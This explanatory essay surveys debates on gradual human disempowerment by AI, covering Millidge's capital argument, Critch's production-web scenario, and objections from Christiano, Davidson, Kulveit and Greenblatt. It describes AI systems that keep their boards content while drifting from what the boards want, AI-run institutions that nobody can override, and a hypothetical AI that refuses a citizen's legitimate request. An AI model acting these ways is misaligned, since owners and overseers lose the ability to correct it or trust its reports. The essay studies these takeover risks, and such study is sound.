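In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge argues that even if people own all the capital when the transition begins, they would lose most of their share. He mainly compares them to the landowning aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. These aristocracies owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics just before many new investments became profitable, yet within 100 to 200 years they had little or no importance. This happened violently in many countries but peacefully in others.

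Millidge thinks this happened partly because the valuable kind of capital changed. Factories and railways earned more than farmland and could expand much further. An industrialist could borrow enough to buy one factory or mine, reinvest the profits, and overtake families who had started with far more.

The aristocrats could in theory have protected themselves by buying a small stake in every new business, but most of the growth went to new firms, which are hard to buy into. Even now, an ordinary investor can buy shares in the big established companies through an index fund but not in every start-up.

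Landowners also couldn't charge newcomers as much as the land was worth to the newcomers. They could take nearly the whole surplus from farm tenants, because a field's yield was fairly predictable and tenants had few alternatives. But factory owners knew much better than landowners what a factory on a given site would earn, so they paid less rent than they would have been willing to pay and kept the difference. Millidge calls this leakage and expects AI agents to build up capital of their own in the same way.

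If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round of investment, the losses compound, and after a hundred rounds they keep about 37% of their original share. Millidge thinks the real loss per round would be much larger, since existing owners in today's economy probably capture less than half of new value. Fast growth would also shorten each round.

One commenter on the post pointed out that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors, and that very few descendants of the old landowning class live off rent today. Even if they are right, many of the families could have done well in absolute terms while their share of wealth collapsed, and Millidge agrees that the same could happen to humanity. He thinks most people would probably live much better than now during the transition, which he expects to last for decades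 or centuries.

Another commenter objects that the industrialists who overtook the aristocracy were working for themselves. If the industrialists and workers had been aligned AIs, aristocrats who owned a certain percentage of the capital would also have had that percentage of the industrialists and workers, all devoted to making them richer. Some owners might still lose wealth, but it would go to other humans. Millidge's argument shows how a particular group of owners can lose its position, but it shows that humans as a whole would lose theirs only if AI systems keep what they earn.

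Millidge seems to see this, because his remedy is to prevent autonomous AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and earn enough to cover their own costs. He sees little direct economic reason to build such systems, and thinks they would more likely come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from businesses gradually giving AI more autonomy because each finds it convenient.

Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might effectively "own themselves". A company could have AI managers and no active human shareholders, people could grow fond of AI companions and leave them money, or a legislature could decide that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems deserve property rights. Davidson doubts that competition would do much to bring this about, because a person can let an AI manage their fortune unsupervised and still own it. That seems right about formal title, so whether AIs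 come to own property would depend more on law and sentiment than on efficiency. Whether an owner who did this would still be in control is a separate question from whether they could afford food.

Someone could also seize people's capital, as revolutionary governments seized the estates of many aristocrats. A share certificate protects its holder only while courts will enforce it and officials will obey the courts.

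### How small a share is too small?

None of this says how small the human share would have to become before people starved. A simple calculation gives a rough idea.

Suppose people receive a share s of all income and spend a fraction a of it on some fixed resource. Machines, or whoever directs their spending, receive the rest and spend a fraction b of it on the same resource. Everyone pays the same price, so each side gets the resource in proportion to what it spends:

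people's share of the resource = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

For example, suppose people receive 1% of all income and spend half of it on the resource, while machines receive the other 99% and spend 10% of it on the resource. People then spend 0.5% of all income on the resource and machines spend 9.9%, so people get 0.5/10.4 of the resource, or about 4.8%.

The size of the economy doesn't appear in the formula. If total income doubles, both sides bid twice as much for a resource whose quantity is fixed, its price doubles, and people can buy no more of it than before. So the hope that people could live on a small share of a very rich AI economy works only for goods that machines can keep making more of.

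The same point applies to models of income after full automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) derives a condition for labour income to collapse as the tasks that only humans can do shrink towards nothing. Labour income collapses only if this shrinkage outweighs any productivity gains, both from AI helping people in the remaining tasks and in the surrounding economy. Wages could therefore hold up well even close to full automation. But if the economy grew a thousandfold while a person's wage stayed constant, that wage would become a tiny share of total income and buy a tiny share of the land.

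Whether 4.8% is enough depends on what people need. Take sunlight as the fixed resource, since crops and solar panels both use it.

- **Food.** A person needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day, which is about 100 watts. Eight billion people need about 8×10¹¹ watts.
- **Sunlight.** About 1,361 watts per square metre reach the top of the atmosphere on the side facing the Sun. Earth reflects around 30% of this and absorbs about 1.2×10¹⁷ watts in total. Human food is about 0.0007% of that.
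- **Farming.** Crops capture very little of the light that falls on them. If 0.1% of it ends up as food, feeding everyone takes about 0.7% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

With the same spending fractions as before, people would get less than 0.7% of the sunlight once their share of income fell below about 0.14%.

The figure of 0.1% for farming is about right for a typical field of cereals. A yield of four tonnes per hectare provides nearly 0.2 watts of food energy per square metre, averaged over the year, while sunlight on the field averages a little under 200 watts per square metre. The percentage is lower for agriculture as a whole, because farmers also grow animal feed, fibre and fuel, and because people waste a lot of food. Most sunlight also falls on the sea, where people don't grow crops. If the competition is for land, it is better to start from the share of the world's land used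 for crops, which is roughly a tenth. People who needed to keep all of that cropland would be in trouble at a much higher share of income than an estimate based on sunlight suggests.

| Assumptions | Share of the resource that people need | Income share below which they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight, with 0.1% of it becoming food | 0.7% | 0.14% |
| The same, but machines spend 50% of their income on it | 0.7% | 0.7% |
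| Sunlight, with 1% of it becoming food through better technology | 0.07% | 0.014% |
| Land, with a tenth of it needed for crops | 10% | 2.2% |

The results differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so the 0.14% isn't a forecast. The fraction that machines would spend is especially uncertain, because nobody has observed an economy of this kind. People's spending would also change. If they spent everything on food, they could survive on about half the income share shown in each row. The calculation leaves out waste heat and pollution, which could ruin farmland that people still owned. It also treats the supply as fixed, even though machines could look for energy in space. Millidge thinks humanity's long-term survival depends partly on whether AI systems find it easier to expand outwards than to price people out.

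Still, people would have to lose almost all of their share to reach these thresholds. If they lost 1% of it in each round of investment, as in Millidge's example, it would take around 650 rounds to fall from full ownership to 0.14%. If they lost half each time, it would take about ten. The argument therefore depends a lot on how much people lose per round, and nobody has a good estimate of that for an economy run by AI.

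Owning the scarce resource would slow the decline. A family that owns a farm doesn't have to outbid anyone to use it, and benefits from higher rents if it rents the land out. In Song's model, each person's share of the scarce good is a weighted average of their share of the asset and their share of other purchasing power. If ownership of the asset has a weight of 10%, people who own half the land and almost nothing else still get to use 5% of it. They could keep more, but they choose to rent out most of their land and buy other things.

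### The people below the average

The calculation treats humanity as one customer, which hides the most likely victims. Suppose people receive 1% of income, which by the sunlight figures buys about seven times what everyone needs. If half of them own all the human wealth and the other half own nothing, four billion people still can't buy any food.

Most people without savings live on wages, or on support from relatives and governments who rely on wages and taxes. If labour became worthless, these people would be in danger long before average wealth looked alarming. Frozen shares of wealth would not help them, since they would have no money for their AI advisers to invest. Outbidding could therefore cause mass death even while humanity as a whole was extremely rich.

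It would also be very cheap to prevent. If governments taxed all income and spent the revenue only on the resource needed for food, a tax of about 0.07% would secure enough for eight billion people on the sunlight figures, or about 1.1% on the land figures. Machines would also have to farm and deliver the food, but this shouldn't add much to the cost if labour is nearly free.

Land is also fairly easy to tax. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that taxing a resource doesn't reduce its supply if nobody can make more of it. As long as governments can collect such taxes, they can in principle compensate workers so that automation leaves nobody worse off. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) makes a similar case for taxing energy, because AI needs it and officials can measure how much a firm uses. But the paper gives reasons to think such taxes may not be enough to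 reduce inequality as AI advances. Separating the value of land from the value of what's built on it can also be difficult.

The form of the help matters somewhat. Song finds that cash leaves recipients at least as well off, by their own judgment, as goods of the same value, but that providing the goods directly is the cheapest way to guarantee everyone a minimum. For something in fixed supply, a government could issue equal ration points that nobody can sell. Everyone would get the same amount, but people couldn't make trades that benefit both sides.

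Giving everyone an equal plot of land can reduce inequality in access or create it. In one of Song's simulations, the people with the most land also had the most purchasing power, and dividing the land equally halved the inequality in access. In another, the people with more land had less of everything else, and access was perfectly equal before the land was divided. Dividing it equally created as much inequality as remained after the reform in the first simulation.

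The cost of a transfer is therefore a weak reason to expect starvation. Anyone who predicts starvation has to argue that nobody would make the transfer, and governments that no longer depend on their citizens might not make it. Millidge is more hopeful about this than about capital. He expects people's political power on Earth to outlast their economic power, and thinks states would probably distribute a good deal of the surplus.

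Extinction would require a far more complete failure than mass death would. On the sunlight figures, one person who kept 0.1% of the world's income and spent half of it on sunlight could feed between five and six billion people. Anyone with a millionth of that income could feed several thousand. For this mechanism to kill everyone, all the remaining owners would have to lose their money or control of it, including those who only wanted to feed themselves.

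## Machine industry that makes Earth unlivable

People who own farmland don't have to outbid anyone for food, but their crops still need water and tolerable temperatures. Industry can ruin both without buying the land. In this ending, mines, factories and power stations expand until humans can no longer live on the planet, even though nobody attacks them or takes their money.

### The production web

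The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a version of this story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted online in March 2021. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors share the world and none dominates it. In each of Critch's stories, humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person or machine is the cause.

The main story begins when technology companies sell office software that analyzes a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so firms in almost every industry adopt the software.

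The most automated firms can close deals faster than anyone else, and they increasingly trade with one another. They include builders, utilities, suppliers of materials, and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they produce everything they need to keep running. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

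At first people benefit greatly, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. The low prices also protect the web from competition law, which mostly depends on whether consumers are worse off, and that would be hard to prove in court. Regulators lose track of what the firms are doing once the firms stop using human-run banks, which are too slow for them. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms still serve people or merely keep them happy.

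Eventually everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended, and people rely on them for basic needs. The firms have no further reason to keep people happy. They gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until no humans are left.

In other versions of Critch's story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves to keep up. In the version with automated banks, governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then use looser rules to attract the firms and grow rich, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. To shut the web down, governments would have to fight a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them.

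Critch tells more than one version because they all end the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who is in front. He thinks competitive pressure to produce works similarly, so that if regulators closed one firm or fixed its AI, another firm would take over its role. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the process more generally in *TASRA* (2023). *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that *TASRA* sorts AI risks to society by whether anybody intends harm.

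The 2021 story describes in detail how people lose control, but it covers the deaths in a single sentence. Industry could exhaust some of the story's three examples of vital resources much more easily than others.

Oxygen would be the hardest for industry to deplete. Burning all known fossil fuel reserves would use up less than 1% of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and some people live permanently at altitudes where the air contains only a little more than half as much oxygen as at sea level. Drinking water would be easy to replace. Removing the salt from seawater takes around 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so three litres a day for eight billion people would need about 3.5 gigawatts, the output of a few large nuclear reactors. People would die of thirst only if nobody who controlled any machines used them to do this. Farmland is the most vulnerable of the three, because industry could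 build on it, poison it or overheat it.

### Would the owners allow it?

In the discussion of the 2021 post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy said the story seemed to her to describe ordinary misalignment, because the management software wasn't pursuing its owners' goals. She accepted that AI systems working for different owners could harm one another's interests, as fishing crews do when they empty a shared sea, but she didn't find this in the story. Critch replied that he had meant to describe this kind of harm.

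Paul Christiano had the same reaction as Kosoy. Critch describes the firms as maximising production, and Christiano asked why any firm would do this if its AI worked for the shareholders. He agreed that competition would push firms to automate, trade with the web and produce as efficiently as they could. But a firm whose AI worked for its shareholders would do all this too, and the shareholders could then decide how to use the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, the AI would presumably work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

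Christiano asked Critch what an AI chief executive would be thinking as its firm stopped benefiting people. If the AI no longer cared about the firm's owners, Christiano argued, then Kosoy was right that the problem was misalignment. If it did care about the owners but would lose to competitors by helping them, Critch should be able to say how helping them would put the firm at a disadvantage. Christiano couldn't see why a firm would have to stop listening to its shareholders to accumulate resources.

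Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls compound, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He imagined a board that meets its AI chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the firm down and competitors skip theirs, so the board tells the AI to carry on without meeting. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch suggested that competition law might be one of the obstacles.

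Christiano didn't accept that such an AI was even roughly aligned. In his view, an AI that keeps its board content while moving further from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. An AI that knows its actions will kill the board members is an even clearer one.

This is partly a disagreement about the word "aligned", which the definition of intent alignment helps to settle. An AI that knowingly works towards its owners' deaths isn't trying to do what they want, unless they want to die, but an AI that doesn't realise what it is doing could still meet the definition. So for the production web to kill people without misalignment, AI systems capable of running the world's industry must either fail to see that it is destroying the farmland, or see this and be unable to get anyone to act.

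Another commenter pointed out that a firm can raise its share price while harming its shareholders, for example by poisoning the town where one of them lives. This is a good answer to part of Christiano's objection, because it explains why owners might put up with pollution even when their AI does what they ask. But it works best when the owners receive most of the profit and other people suffer most of the harm. It is weaker when owners expect the pollution to kill them, because a higher share price would then be of little use to them.

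Another comment described a simple model with two AI systems, each giving 90% of its weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. Suppose each has learned its best response to the other, and the only stable outcome is a ruthless competition that makes Earth uninhabitable. The systems would then cause a disaster together even though each is close to human values. The commenter doubted that very capable systems would get stuck in such a competition, since being bad at bargaining would also make them bad at acquiring resources.

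### How much does caring about people cost?

Critch expected organisations that pursue only more resources to outgrow those that also pursue something else, such as a good life for people. Christiano's deeper objection was that the difference in growth would be far too small to matter.

In his example, the average owner saves 99% of their income and one owner saves 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the less thrifty owner's share has fallen by about half, or by around 31% if wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate. That owner would still be thousands of times richer and would have spent 5% of a rapidly growing income on other things throughout. Keeping people safe and comfortable should cost much less than that, so owners who pay for it could stay competitive.

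Critch responded with a story about two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency forms within one of them and gives it a productivity advantage too small to alarm anyone. Over time such advantages add up, the rival culture feels threatened, and its leaders let a similar group grow in their own society. Eventually the two groups dominate both cultures, although each leader made only sensible decisions about keeping up.

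Christiano asked why the efficiency group would grow faster, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. Critch said that the easiest way for those people to gain influence would often be to copy the efficiency group or invest in it. He also said that the group's branches in different countries would cooperate unusually well because they all wanted the same simple thing. Christiano didn't see why they would cooperate so well. A manufacturer that gave its best methods to foreign competitors would earn less than one that sold them, so competition should favour the seller.

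They didn't resolve this, and Critch said he would try to clear up the confusion in a later post. Christiano's argument about ordinary competition seems stronger, because Critch never identified a large and lasting cost of looking after people. But the savings example assumes that owners can keep what they have, so it doesn't cover a war or a competitor's factory that poisons everyone's farmland at once.

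### Owners who accept extinction

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) later argued that obedient AI might fail to save people for a different reason: some of the humans giving the orders wouldn't mind if humanity ended.

Critch calls the process "industrial dehumanization". In his scenario, companies automate one industry after another until the automated industries can sustain an economy without human workers or customers. Healthcare, farming, education and entertainment shrink because machines don't need them. People then die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of these. Critch put the chance of this at about 50%, on top of the risk of losing control of an early AI system.

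Critch calls the attitude that drives this process "successionism". Successionists expect machines to replace humanity within our lifetimes, and accept it. He expects 1–10% of people to tolerate the change, and to gain power from it until they die too. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. From these conversations, he guesses that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are okay with human extinction in the service of other goals. This is a personal impression, and people may say such things more readily than they would act on them.

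Successionism answers Kosoy and Christiano, because an AI that helps a successionist build a factory that ruins the local water supply is doing what its user wants. But it also changes the 2021 story, in which the disaster was a failure of cooperation that almost nobody wanted. The disaster now requires a minority who can see it coming and carry on anyway.

That minority would have to overcome everyone else. A commenter on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* noted that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. The commenter thought the bigger obstacles would be getting people to agree that extinction was coming and on which policies would prevent it. If successionists start with a few per cent of the world's resources, Critch also has to explain why they would grow faster than everyone else, the question Christiano asked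 in 2021.

Critch proposes building up businesses that serve people, such as healthcare companies, because their owners have commercial reasons to lobby for policies that keep people alive. Another commenter asked how such businesses could keep this influence if humans had no economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that they couldn't, and said that humans would have to keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. So his proposal works only if people begin while they still have some of that power.

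The same commenter doubted that slow industrial change would kill people, since AI capable of causing it could also cause much faster disasters. Critch replied that he counts those disasters separately when they follow from a loss of control. He agreed that if everyone died within about ten years, a loss of control would be the likely cause, but he was also considering cases where the deaths take until 2050.

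### Greenblatt's list

In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt listed several ways in which a failure to coordinate could end badly. He found all of them at least somewhat plausible:

- misaligned AI systems seek power for themselves;
- people use AI to seize power;
- weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones, spread so widely that someone is likely to use them;
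- industry grows explosively and does extreme damage to the environment, perhaps even boiling the oceans.

Greenblatt observed that the 2025 paper doesn't describe these mechanisms and that its proposed remedies mostly wouldn't help against them. The paper does leave out industrial damage of this kind.

He thought only misaligned AI would very plausibly take power away from all humans. He considered it quite plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflicts during the transition to advanced AI, but he didn't see why biological weapons would kill everyone. He also doubted that people would still be failing to coordinate by the time industry was boiling the oceans.

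### How much industry would overheat the planet?

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A data centre turns its electricity into heat almost at once, and a car warms the air, the road and its own brakes. This waste heat is separate from the greenhouse effect, so it would remain a problem even if industry emitted no carbon dioxide.

Waste heat from human energy use is currently too small to affect the global climate much. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts, which is about 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over Earth's surface of about 510 trillion square metres. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has a warming effect of about 4 watts per square metre. Waste heat would match this if energy use grew to roughly 100 times its present level.

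At 3% growth a year, that would take 156 years. A machine economy that doubled its energy use every year would get there in less than seven. Nobody has shown that industry could grow that fast, but robots that build more robots would remove one of the main limits on growth today, the supply of workers.

| Energy use compared with today | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Doublings | Years at 3% growth | Rough effect |
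|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 | 6.6 | 156 | About 3°C of warming, similar to a doubling of carbon dioxide |
| 400 times | 16 | 8.6 | 203 | About 12°C of warming, if temperature rises in proportion |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 10 | 234 | Total heating comes close to the most that a hot, wet atmosphere can lose to space |

These temperature estimates are rough, because heat released at the surface doesn't affect the climate in quite the same way as carbon dioxide, and the world might warm more or less than in proportion. The oceans also take decades or longer to warm fully, so a rapidly growing industry could pass a dangerous level before people felt the full warming.

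The last row comes closest to Greenblatt's boiling oceans. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and normally sheds extra heat by warming up and radiating more. But a hot atmosphere full of water vapour can radiate only about 280 to 300 watts per square metre. If total heating stayed above this limit, the planet would keep warming until the oceans evaporated. The oceans are so large that boiling them away would take more than 5,000 years, even if all the waste heat in the last row went into the water.

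An industry could kill most of humanity with less than half the waste heat needed to threaten the oceans. With 12°C of warming, many inhabited places would sometimes be too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors, and harvests would probably fail across much of the world.

The calculation applies to fossil fuels, nuclear power and fusion, and to sunlight that satellites collect in space and beam down. Solar panels on the ground add little net heat because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight. Using the electricity mainly moves that heat elsewhere. Panels add some heat where they cover pale sand, which would have reflected more of the light.

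An industry that ran on solar panels would run short of land instead. A panel that turns 20% of sunlight into electricity produces about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over the year. Producing 2,000 terawatts, or 100 times what people use today, would take 50 million square kilometres of panels, about a third of all the land on Earth. Some of that would probably be farmland, and people would have to bid against machines for it. Industry could also move into space, where its heat wouldn't warm Earth.

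Waste heat is also easier to stop than warming from carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries after a power station closes. Machines stop producing waste heat as soon as someone switches them off. The oceans would take time to cool, but even a late agreement to switch off the machines would greatly improve people's chances of survival, provided they could still enforce it.

### Why nobody would stop it

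This ending explains well how losing influence could leave people worse off. An overheated or poisoned planet would harm people even if they kept their money and property, every machine followed its instructions, and nobody wished them ill. They could be left with nowhere to grow food.

Extreme global heating would also largely explain how mass harm could become extinction, because it would leave few places to escape to, whereas a famine might spare countries with good harvests. Rich people could still build sealed, cooled shelters and grow food under electric light. If 1% to 2% of the electricity became energy in food, growing enough for one person would take 5 to 10 kilowatts. A shelter for ten thousand people would then use up to 100 megawatts for food, about as much as a large data centre. Extinction would require even these shelters to fail, perhaps because machines took their power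 supply or because the heat lasted longer than their equipment.

An unlivable Earth would kill owners and rulers along with everyone else, so they would have an excellent reason to stop the damage. This scenario doesn't by itself explain why they would fail to. It has to assume that they have already lost control of industry, don't see the danger in time, accept it, or can't agree on limits.

How hard it is to reach an agreement depends on how many parties are involved. Suppose 1,000 equal firms produce all the waste heat. If one firm halves its output, the total falls by only 0.05%, so the firm makes a large sacrifice and hardly cools the planet. If two blocs of countries each produce half the heat, one bloc can cut the total by 25% on its own by halving its output. Governments can also impose limits on all the firms in their territory. In the discussion of Critch's 2021 post, one participant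 argued that a handful of powers could force a slowdown, and that they already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Aligned AI advisers might also help these powers reach an agreement.

Another participant compared waste heat to nuclear war and climate change. Countries have avoided nuclear war for decades, partly because leaders know that they would probably die in it. Countries have done much worse at limiting climate change, where the harm comes slowly and falls mostly on other people. Waste heat could resemble climate change at first and nuclear war later. Governments might still argue about who should cut back at 100 times today's energy use, but hardly anyone could doubt the danger at 400 times.

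If energy use grew 3% a year, people would have 47 years between those two levels, and Greenblatt's scepticism seems justified. If it doubled every year, they would have only two. Even two years might be enough to switch off some power stations, unless people had come to rely on the same machines for food, water and defence. In Critch's version with the automated banks, people do depend on the firms, so governments would have to fight those people as well as the firms.

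## Owners and rulers losing control along with everyone else

Starvation or an overheated planet could kill everyone only if the richest and most powerful people lost control too. So a defender of the final step has to explain why disempowerment would continue once a few owners and rulers held nearly all the influence.

### Who would have to lose control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson presses this objection harder than anyone else. He accepts that states could stop serving citizens whose labour they no longer need, without anyone plotting it. Elites could let markets and culture run their course while everyone else lost influence. But he thinks the result would be power concentration.

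A few companies and a few countries, mainly the United States and China, lead AI development. Davidson estimates that dozens of people control them. If engineers had solved alignment, these people could have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them that they were heading for disaster. He asks why they would still compete so fiercely, or accept such extreme cultural change, that they lost control themselves. He says he cannot see concretely how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the AI companies would end up without power.

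Davidson thinks owners and rulers would have aligned AI, formal authority and wealth on their side. Competition would have to be stronger than all three together for them to lose control. He wants examples of harmful things that competition would push people to do, such as giving up food production, with some analysis of how strong the pressure would be. When he tries to think of examples himself, the pressure doesn't seem strong enough.

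He also describes a fallback in which the leaders could retreat to a bunker, or have their brains scanned, while AI systems fought a ferocious economic or military competition on their behalf. Afterwards, the leaders would take charge of whatever their AI systems had won.

The bunker example shows that a ruler can stop making decisions without losing control for good. The ruler loses it permanently only if the AI keeps the winnings, somebody else takes them, or the ruler no longer wants them back.

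### Giving AI systems a legal claim

AI systems could lawfully keep the gains if they had the right to own property. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, who had asked for a complete story of how the catastrophe happens, argued when discussing the paper by Kulveit and colleagues that its account requires several features of the present world to fail, including the limits on AI rights. He thought that losing these features would fairly obviously be catastrophic in many more situations than the paper describes, so it might be better to protect them directly than to attempt something more "systemic".

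Raymond Douglas replied that the limits on AI rights would probably fail first, and humans could then lose their wealth without anyone breaking the law. But a court or legislature would have to grant those rights, and rulers could foresee the decision and block it. Douglas's reply is strongest if AIs gain rights in small steps that each look harmless.

Owners might also give up control knowingly. One of the paper's authors, replying to Davidson, imagined people accepting a deal in which they are rich and powerful for the next hundred years and then their AI takes over and does as it pleases. People who refuse such deals have to compete with those who accept them, so they face pressure to accept too.

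Davidson objected that this story seems to involve misalignment, since an owner could hand over to an AI that represented the owner's interests. The author denied this, arguing that reality can force people to choose between short-term and long-term goals, and that they often choose the short term. This seems possible, especially for an elderly ruler who cares little about what happens afterwards. But a hundred years would not appeal much to somebody who expects advanced medicine to keep them alive for a thousand, and Davidson expects people to know by then that they have long lives ahead.

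Owners also rely on the state to enforce their property rights, as Jan Kulveit pointed out in a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson answered that they already rely on it completely today. Another commenter, defending Kulveit's point, said that a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and the owners' safety would depend on whoever controlled the state.

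### Kings who became figureheads

Kulveit doubts that formal authority would keep its value. His example is the British monarchy. UK officials do many things in the King's name, including collecting taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from a chain of organisations that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first the monarch had a lot of say over the customs and could spend the money, but today's King has very little say in either. An owner or president could likewise keep receiving income and signing laws while having hardly any influence over what the money or the laws did.

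Kulveit also rejects the idea that dozens of people control today's large states and corporations. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than they control it.

A commenter objected that the English and French kings fought to keep their power. Charles I tried to overrule Parliament and was executed. James II tried again, and Parliament replaced him with a king who agreed to give up most royal powers. In France, Louis XVI resisted his Assembly and was also executed. Later British kings surrendered their remaining powers peacefully, but they had seen what could happen if they refused. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems violently overthrowing some governments while the rest surrendered, which is a conventional AI takeover.

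Another commenter thought kings had lost their purpose. Medieval kings had great power in theory, but they depended on landowners and nobles, who put up with them because the royal court settled disputes without much bloodshed. When kings later tried to take the power they had always claimed, the nobles had less reason to want a king.

The monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it. But kings lost their power to other people, who had money, soldiers and ambitions of their own. The comparison doesn't show how all humans could lose power, as gradual disempowerment requires. It also suggests that rulers might be safer in future than kings were. Charles I needed Parliament to raise taxes and needed men to fight for him. A ruler with obedient autonomous weapons and an automated economy would need neither, so the same change that weakens citizens would remove the main reason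 kings had to give way.

### AI that serves the office

If weapons are obedient, someone still has to decide whom they obey. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI systems inside an institution would serve the institution's interests, even against the wishes of the people who nominally run it.

Kulveit defends this assumption with a dilemma. If the American government's AI systems serve the state in general, humans end up approving whatever the systems propose, and no person has any real power. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight to prevent. People who wanted to avoid a dictatorship might therefore push the government towards AI that nobody commands. This is probably the best reason to expect total disempowerment without misaligned AI, because it relies on a precaution that many people would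 support.

David Duvenaud has described a version of this in which a government AI follows a muddled constitution that rival factions have edited. One party might add a clause about economic growth, and its opponents another that protects existing programmes. Both sides might then agree that no official may override the AI, because each fears what the other would order. Each clause has a sensible purpose, but the AI might combine them into policies that nobody wanted, and nobody would have the authority to overrule it. An amendment procedure would keep people in charge if enough of them could still agree to use it.

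Davidson asked why officeholders wouldn't see this coming and adjust the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would ignore the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. Ryan Greenblatt raised similar doubts in another exchange with the paper's defenders. He accepted that handing every organisation to an AI devoted to its mission statement would cause trouble, but he thought people with power would be too shrewd to do it. In his view, shareholders and board members want to keep their influence and can vote selfishly to protect it, without having to cooperate with anyone. If a few organisations went astray anyway, the others could take them to court.

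In a hypothetical from one reply to Greenblatt, a person asks a wise and harmless AI for help. The AI politely agrees that the person is losing influence and says that only a massive reform of government would help. It declines to explain how to bring this about and offers mental health advice instead, because destabilising the government is illegal and government-aligned overseers are watching the conversation.

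A safeguard that stops AI from helping with a coup could also stop it from helping people regain control. This is mainly a problem for ordinary citizens, because a head of government could ask for the law to be changed.

Kulveit's dilemma also applies much better to democracies than to dictatorships. A dictator doesn't have to reassure an opposition and can make the AI answer to him personally. If even one such ruler kept control of a powerful state, humanity would not be totally disempowered, however grim life under him might be. A defender of the argument has to explain why dictators would lose control too, perhaps because states with a human in command fell behind states without one.

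### Advice that nobody wants

Davidson's objection relies heavily on truthful AI advisers. One respondent to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepted that such advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why today's political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad ones. The respondent cited examples collected by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who calls the pattern the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom".

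On this view, good advice doesn't help leaders who won't ask for it. A leader needs some judgement to pick an adviser, ask about the right problem and accept an unwelcome answer, so anyone who can do this is already fairly wise. A leader who lacks that judgement, and has always preferred flatterers, may choose an AI that flatters too.

Greenblatt's argument is less vulnerable to this than Davidson's. It requires only that some powerful people ask whether they will lose power because of a change, and even foolish leaders tend to care about that. He would be surprised if people lost everything because they never asked. Many rulers have ignored warnings of a coup, but they usually lost power to somebody who had been paying attention.

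A warning might also fail to persuade if the danger was remote. Another comment under Davidson's post suggested that AI advisers would be less likely to give enough warning if the danger was a much worse future rather than everyone's death. A leader can expect to live comfortably in that worse future, and so might soon lose interest if an adviser raised the subject.

Another participant in the exchange with Greenblatt doubted that competition would leave time for advice once AI could simulate a human meeting in seconds. Greenblatt replied that he didn't object to AI making the decisions. He cared about who finally got to spend the profits. They were talking about different kinds of control, since the ruler in the bunker has given up making decisions but would still get to spend the profits.

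### Ideas that no longer need living followers

A ruler could lose control even with perfectly obedient AI if they no longer wanted the winnings. Changes in culture could cause this. Kulveit and colleagues think harmful ideologies are limited by their need for living followers, but AI could remove that limit.

The Shakers ran into this limit. They were an American religious movement that required celibacy, and they dwindled from several thousand members at their nineteenth-century peak to almost none. With AI preachers and automated farms, such a movement could keep gaining money and influence after its last member had died.

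Davidson agrees that this limit would disappear. A group that preached human extinction would no longer fall behind its rivals when its own members stopped working or died. But he thinks the makers of culture would still have to offer something that living people wanted, because people have strong instincts to stay alive and he expects them to own enormous wealth. People who took up harmful ideas would also do visibly badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were thriving.

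Kulveit thinks this treats people's preferences as if they came from outside culture. Economists usually take what consumers want as given, but culture largely determines what they want, so whoever produces most of the culture can shape the demand for it. His example is anonymous Twitter accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, many of them very poor. He says they often influence right-wing political discussion in the United States, and even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer.

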